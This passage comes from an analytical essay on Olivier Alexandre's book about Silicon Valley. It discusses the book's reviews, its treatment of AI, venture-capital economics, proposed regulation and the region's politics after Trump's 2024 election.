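Near the end of the book, Alexandre judges that the region "has succeeded tremendously and failed terribly" (p. 457), in the translation of Abélès's review. Two pages earlier, he quotes a very similar passage from Lee Bailey's *The Enchantments of Technology*, in which Bailey calls it a painful paradox that modern technology "has been so successful, but it has also failed miserably" (p. 455). Bailey is writing about technology in general, and Alexandre applies the idea to one region. If Bailey is right, some of the failures Alexandre lists would have happened wherever the industry had settled.

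Alexandre wants governments to set limits on the industry, hold it to ethical principles and steer its investments towards sustainable development. Abélès reports that he calls in particular for the supervision and control of venture capital. The reviewers do not explain why, but the reasoning follows easily from Alexandre's account of the Valley's economy. Start-ups depend on investors' money long before they earn their own, so a condition on that money could affect a company before millions of people use its product, much earlier than rules about products usually do.

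Supervising venture capital would be difficult in practice. By Alexandre's count, Silicon Valley takes 40% of the venture capital invested in the United States, so a rule that covered only the region would miss the other 60% and give investors a reason to move. A national rule would meet strong opposition. In Le Monde's *Pour la Silicon Valley, «Trump est vu comme une opportunité»* (2025), Alexandre says tech investors saw a threat in Joe Biden's plan to impose social and environmental standards on venture capital. Neither Deubel nor Abélès reports which body would supervise investors or what it could forbid.

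Alexandre does not think the present balance of power is permanent. In March 2026 he reviewed a book by Sébastien Broca on thirty years of criticism of the digital industry. Broca shows that alternatives such as Signal and Mastodon have not weakened the largest companies, and that radical groups have never built a mass movement. In *Les ruses de la raison numérique*, Alexandre finds this history too fatalistic. He objects to the term "big tech" because it suggests that one uniform group has taken control for good, and he points to the decline of Kodak, Nokia, BlackBerry and Yahoo. These examples support only part of his case, because all four companies lost their position mainly to competitors with newer technology. They show that large companies can fall, but not that governments or protesters can bring them down.

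### AI in the 2023 text

Reviewers of the French edition say little about AI, and no chapter title in the English edition mentions it. Deubel lists it as the latest of the waves of innovation that made the Valley the centre of the industry. These run from radio broadcasting in the 1910s through transistors, microprocessors, personal computers, the internet and mobile phones to AI in the 2010s. The early dates are unreliable, since Deubel puts transistors in the 1930s and the first one dates from 1947.

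The date for AI is more informative, because in the 2010s the AI business mostly meant programs that recognised images and speech, translated text or recommended things to buy and watch. Alexandre evidently did not have chatbots in mind. By treating AI as a wave, he also implies that it arrived in an existing system of investors, start-ups and developers, as mobile phones had. His slides give the same impression. One of them, which accompanies investment data for 2011 to 2021, divides the Valley's companies into 47 sectors, with "artificial intelligence" listed between apps and biotechnology.

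AI also appears among the beliefs. On the back cover of the French edition, the publisher says the Valley's scientists foresee the end of death and are working towards machines that surpass human beings. Alexandre discusses the hope that new technologies will lead to a better life as a possible religion of the future, and Abélès connects this hope with AI and transhumanism. When Alexandre listed influential ideas for CNRS News after the book came out, he included the singularity, the idea that machines will at some point improve themselves faster than people can follow.

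Neither Deubel nor Abélès mentions OpenAI, DeepMind, alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) or existential risk (the possibility that AI or something else could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). The book may still cover these subjects, since it is 560 pages long and both accounts of it are short. If it does, the most likely place is the discussion of longtermism, because longtermists have written so much about the risks of AI.

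The book is very unlikely to discuss ChatGPT at length, because OpenAI released the chatbot only four months before the book appeared. Alexandre could have added a good deal to the English edition, which came out in 2025, but its publisher still describes it with nearly the same sentence about the end of death and machines that surpass humans.

### What he has said about AI since

In October 2023, Alexandre told CNRS News that Nairobi, in Kenya, had become an important outsourcing centre for several Silicon Valley companies, including OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. He gave this as an example of how far the Valley extends beyond California. His remark places AI in the same chain of cheap labour as content moderation and component assembly. Users in Paris or San Francisco do not see the work that people in Kenya put into the program.

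Alexandre made his fullest comment in September 2025, when he spoke to University of California Press. He asked what other worlds the Valley's model keeps people from exploring, and gave the examples of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seeking trillions of dollars for his company and Elon Musk calling Mars an absolute priority. He declined to say whether they were right, but objected that treating Silicon Valley as the only model gives its entrepreneurs "a monopoly on our futures", when people could choose their future democratically.

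This is an argument about opportunity costs. Money, engineers and electricity that go into AI are not available for food, water or energy supply, problems that Alexandre says the industry neglects. The argument holds even if AI works as its developers hope. "Monopoly" is too strong, however, because Altman and Musk are rivals with different plans, and Alexandre himself lists Chinese competition and American and European regulation among Silicon Valley's challenges.

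In these two interviews he treats AI as a question of labour, money and political choice. He does not discuss whether people will be able to control AI systems. His December 2025 slides add the label "AI for Good" to the currents of thought in the Valley. His March 2026 review of Broca is about the power of digital companies and does not mention AI.

### Do the Valley's rules apply to large AI companies?

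Alexandre based his account on companies that start with few or no employees and, according to his slides, $100,000 to $1 million in seed money. Readers can only infer whether it also describes a company that needs billions.

Expecting nine failures for every success works badly for investments of $10 billion. Alexandre cites a figure of $69 billion for the region's total venture capital, from the 2025 Silicon Valley Index. That would pay for 69,000 seed investments of $1 million, but only six of $10 billion. If each of those six had a one-in-ten chance of success, investors would have a 47% chance of at least one success, compared with 96% for someone who backs 30 companies at the same odds. Investors on this scale can't safely expect most of their companies to fail, so they would want strong evidence that a company had already passed the stage at which most start-ups fail.

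Introductions would also work differently, because they help investors who receive a hundred proposals a day, and very few people propose a company that needs $10 billion. Personal trust probably matters even more among the few people who can approve such a sum, which would make building the largest AI systems more aristocratic than the rest of the Valley. The competition for developers should be much the same and again favour the richest companies.

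The book's account of storytelling is probably the part that applies best to AI. The more money founders need and the longer investors must wait for a return, the more founders must rely on their description of the future. If they predict that machines will soon surpass human beings, almost any investment looks small by comparison. The beliefs described in the last part of the book would then help founders raise money, whether or not they hold them sincerely.

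Alexandre's remedy suits start-ups better than large AI companies. In March 2025 he told Le Monde that AI needs very large investments, and much of that money can come from sources other than venture capital. By Deubel's figures, Google, Apple and Facebook spent about $90 billion on research and development in 2021, more than the venture capital total for the whole region in the 2025 index. A regulator with power over venture capital could set conditions for a new AI company with a dozen employees, but not for a laboratory that Google funds from its own profits.

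## What reviewers and the press made of it

Abélès wrote the most critical review of the French edition, published in the online journal *La Vie des idées* in May 2023, two months after the book came out. He calls the section that follows developers "clearly the most interesting" because it shows that geniuses are a minority and that most developers are *bricoleurs*, or tinkerers, who work through one problem after another and keep fighting the urge to give up. He also praises the material on recruiting and managing staff, which he considers the key to success in such a competitive industry.

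Abélès would have liked a comparison with other technology regions. He thinks transhumanism, as a controversial subject, deserved more thorough treatment. He also wonders whether the spiritual side of Burning Man has shaped work that people in the industry present as strictly rational. Finally, he argues that Alexandre relies too much on the concepts insiders use to describe themselves, and that this weakens the book's closing call for political control.

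Hervé Lebret, who writes the start-up blog Startup-Book, was far more enthusiastic. He discovered the book through a debate with Alexandre on the radio station France Culture and wrote three posts about it in April 2023. In the last, he called it "definitely the book I wish I had written". His favourite pages (217–234) describe what founding a company is like, including the ups and downs and the illusion of meritocracy. He quotes a line from the end of that passage saying that entrepreneurs "become the imprint of their environment rather than impacting it", which is surprising because the book's central figure, the player, wants to change the world.

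Lebret also corrects some details. According to the book, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins had several difficult years before it made a substantial return on Sun Microsystems and Lotus in the early 1980s (p. 125). Lebret replies that the firm's first fund, from 1972, did particularly well. He seems to be right, because Kleiner Perkins had backed the biotechnology company Genentech, which went public in 1980, two years before Sun and Lotus were founded.

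The other correction concerns Google. According to the book, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia together took 5% of the company in June 1999, on the initiative of the investor Ron Conway. Lebret thinks that they paid $25 million for 34% and that another early investor, Andy Bechtolsheim, introduced them, though he admits he could be wrong. Paying $25 million for 5% would have valued Google at $500 million when it was less than a year old, while 34% implies a value of about $74 million, which is easier to believe. Alexandre's argument about introductions holds either way, since in both versions someone the investors knew brought them in.

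The other responses contain less criticism. Deubel, a retired school inspector, hardly evaluates the book in his summary for economics teachers. Anca Boboc reviewed it in October 2024 in *La Nouvelle Revue du Travail*, a French journal about work. Kirkus Reviews, an American book-review magazine, called the English edition "a fascinating study of Silicon Valley as multiple complex, overlapping communities". University of California Press uses that line to advertise the book, and publishers choose favourable lines, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer had reservations. Academic journals do not seem to have reviewed the English edition yet.

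Fred Turner recommended both editions. On LinkedIn he praised the French one as the work of an outsider who had stayed long enough to learn the system, and for the English one he called Alexandre "the Alexis de Tocqueville of Silicon Valley". Turner knows the region's history as well as anyone, so his opinion is useful, but he also helped bring Alexandre to Stanford and is not a neutral judge.

The French dailies *Le Monde*, *Libération* and *Les Échos* do not seem to have reviewed the book. Most of the coverage was interviews and broadcasts, first on France Culture and in the magazine of the CNRS, Alexandre's employer, and later in *Le Monde* and the monthly *Alternatives Économiques*. The few reviews matter more than their number suggests, because interviewers seldom check what an author tells them. The CNRS magazine, for example, printed his impossible figure for the Valley's area without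 comment.

### One region without a comparison

Abélès and Lebret disagree about how good the book is but share one objection. Lebret notes that Alexandre's account of Silicon Valley's money, universities and specialised services does not explain why nobody has managed to replicate the Valley.

The book's own history shows why this is a problem. Abélès mentions that the book discusses Georges Doriot, a French-born pioneer of venture capital who funded Digital Equipment Corporation, the maker of the first minicomputer. Both were based in Massachusetts. The Boston area had venture capital, great universities and a successful computer industry, but still fell behind Silicon Valley. AnnaLee Saxenian, whose mistaken forecast from 1979 Lebret likes to quote, compared the two regions in her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*. She attributed much of the difference to Californian engineers changing jobs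 often and sharing what they knew, while Boston companies kept their work in-house. Her finding supports Alexandre's emphasis on networks, so a chapter on Boston would have strengthened his case.

Some of his other explanations apply everywhere. He gives an important role to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and to Metcalfe's law, the claim that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users (pp. 47–52). He argues that they set off a virtuous circle of self-fulfilling prophecies, presumably because companies invested assuming both would hold. But chipmakers in Japan or Taiwan could make the same assumption.

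Alexandre's best reply is that the Valley has no real equivalent. He told CNRS Le Journal that nowhere else do so many people work directly or indirectly in tech. One of his interviewees put the world's venture capital at $87 billion, with two thirds of it in the United States and half of that in Silicon Valley (p. 70). That makes $29 billion, or a third of the total. Comparing the Valley with a region that had the same culture but a tenth of the money would be a poor way to test what the culture contributes.

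This is a fair point about the Valley today, but its size is part of what needs explaining. In the 1970s, Boston was a reasonable match for it.

Alexandre's interviews also offer some comparison, because many of the people he met had worked elsewhere. They include the founder who had learned to be secretive in Paris and New York, and the team that raised its money while at MIT and then moved to California. Their testimony is useful but one-sided, since they chose to leave. A later book by Marion Flécher on the world of start-ups looks more closely at France. On Startup-Book, Lebret says that it describes the differences between France and Silicon Valley perfectly, although the comparison is not its main subject.

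### Insiders' words and outside criticism

Abélès's objection to the book's use of insiders' categories is harder to answer, because it concerns the book's main strength. He thinks the notion of the player makes the description effective but also "traps it in a logic" that belongs to developers and investors. He doesn't think the book's closing appeal to political and business leaders can undo this, and he expects the Valley to resist state control for a long time.

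The word "player" shows what he means. It covers both an investor who can let a company fail and the programmer who then loses a job, so it hides the difference in power between them. It excludes cleaners and security guards unless they also hope to change the world with technology. Alexandre describes their working conditions, but his central concept doesn't help him analyze them.

Alexandre's defence is his rule against techno-moralism. He told University of California Press that he cannot debate right and wrong with people because their values are too personal and too rooted in their emotions and lives. Instead, he looks for gaps between people's values and what they do.

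Alexandre gave CNRS Le Journal several examples of the Valley's contradictions. It combines very progressive positions on gay marriage, abortion and surrogacy with an unbridled capitalism that rejects the welfare state. Its companies call their products "immaterial" but run a polluting industry. People in the Valley cannot easily dismiss this kind of criticism as a foreigner's prejudice, because it is based on their own standards.

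It also reaches readers whom a denunciation would put off. In his essay *Tech*, Alexandre hopes that people will understand the industry "without demonizing or idolizing it". Lebret, who admires the Valley, reproduced for his readers a long passage in which the housing activist Brian Basinger calls the system sinister. Alexandre opens his 2026 review of Sébastien Broca's book with a much blunter denunciation by Kirkpatrick Sale, an American radical who in 1995 called for a revival of the Luddites and smashed a computer to make his point. That was unlikely to persuade people in the computer industry.

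But a critic who looks only for contradictions will miss harms that involve no hypocrisy. A company that announces it wants to automate thousands of people out of their jobs, and then does so, is acting in line with its values. Insiders' values are also a weak basis for regulation. Deubel's summary ends by saying that politics should redirect Tech towards its own objective, to "make the world better", but opponents of regulation could say the same. To argue for control of venture capital, Alexandre needs a standard from outside the industry, such as sustainable development, and a defence of it against people who reject it. Abélès is right that the ending needs more argument than the book gives it. He is less convincing about the book's description of the Valley, which is often critical even when it uses the Valley's own words.

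### The Valley and Trump

The 2023 book describes Silicon Valley as a region of pragmatic progressives and liberals who mostly vote Democrat (p. 394). Less than two years later, several of the region's best-known figures were supporting Donald Trump. In March 2025 Alexandre told Le Monde that this shift had still been unthinkable a year and a half earlier, about six months after the book came out, so he plainly had not foreseen it when he wrote the book.

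However, Alexandre denied that most of the Valley had moved. Trump's share of the vote in San Francisco rose from 9% in 2016 to 16% in 2024, and Alexandre says that it stayed below 25% in the Valley's three counties. In *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, a report for the Associated Press, Riccardi (2025) writes that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley voted against Trump, so his share could have been somewhat above 25%. He received about 28% in Santa Clara County, the historic centre of the industry, so Alexandre's figure can be right only for the three counties combined. The Democrats still won easily on any of these figures.

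Votes are an imperfect measure of what tech workers think, though. Most residents do not work in tech, and many of the region's tech workers are from other countries and probably cannot vote. Political donations are better evidence of opinion within the industry. Alexandre reports that employees of Netflix, Google and Apple still gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. Donors are more politically committed than their colleagues, but if the staff had moved to the right along with their bosses, some of that shift should have appeared in the donations.

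Alexandre says that more of the billionaires supported Kamala Harris than Trump, but that Trump's supporters were more vocal and spent more. Bill Gates reportedly gave Harris $50 million, while Elon Musk spent over $250 million backing Trump. Alexandre sorts Trump's supporters into an inner circle (Musk, Peter Thiel and David Sacks), self-declared patriots such as the investor Marc Andreessen, and opportunists such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos.

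His explanation begins with the economic pressures on technology companies. They faced higher interest rates and Chinese competition, while AI was disrupting the industry and required very large investments. Guillaud (2026), in *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l'oligarchie*, presents extracts from a book by JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who write from the perspective of organised tech workers. One extract also attributes the billionaires' move to the industry's slump after the pandemic. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Harris's supporters faced the same interest rates and AI costs.

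Regulation and personal grievances may account for some of the difference. Joe Biden's administration introduced rules on AI, which Trump promised to repeal, and appointed Lina Khan, a critic of the largest technology companies, to enforce competition law. It also proposed taxing unrealised capital gains and strictly regulating cryptocurrencies. In 2020, when Musk wanted to reopen his factories during the pandemic, a Californian Democrat swore at him online, and he replied "message received". In 2021, Biden left Tesla out of a summit on electric cars.

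Alexandre also mentions a controversial AI bill in California, which he says was withdrawn. He may mean SB 1047, the best known of these bills, but the legislature passed that one and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom is a Democrat, so the episode gave AI companies reason to fear some Democrats but be grateful to another.

The claim that the Valley is mostly Democratic therefore still describes its voters, but it is a poor guide to the Valley's political influence. By Alexandre's own account, a few thousand people hold the leading roles, so their opinions should count for much more than their number of votes suggests. In 2025 he told Le Monde about a small but influential line of reactionary conservatives that goes back to the origins of Stanford University. They believe that affirmative action leads to mediocrity and that the country should favour the most intelligent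 people and the best entrepreneurs. Abélès, Deubel and Lebret report nothing like this from the 2023 text. Abélès's complaint that the book should have examined the Valley's ideologies more closely looks stronger since the election.

People in Silicon Valley can vote Democrat and still distrust the state. Delépine's *Olivier Alexandre, sociologue au CNRS et spécialiste de l'industrie du numérique* (2025) is a four-page interview that appeared in the monthly *Alternatives Économiques* in February 2025. Its headline quotes Alexandre as saying that "Elon Musk and Tech" want to shrink the public sphere for the benefit of the private one. A few weeks later he told *Le Monde* that people in the Valley are naturally drawn to the idea that the company is the basic political unit and must limit the influence of outside bodies such as states and trade unions. Support for Trump himself was narrower.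 On Startup-Book in April 2025, Lebret was amazed and embarrassed by how many people in the Valley had apparently gone over to Trump, but thought the shift less impressive than it looked.

Alexandre told Le Monde that many who joined the alliance with Trump had wanted to stop Harris more than they believed in him, and he doubted that an industry built on immigration could stay allied for long with voters who wanted closed borders. The two sides had already clashed in late 2024 over Sriram Krishnan, an Indian-born engineer whom Trump chose as an AI adviser. Sixteen months after that interview, Journal du Net's *Big Tech* (2026) still described the Valley's conservative turn as opportunism, and judged that it had paid off but carried considerable risks for the companies.
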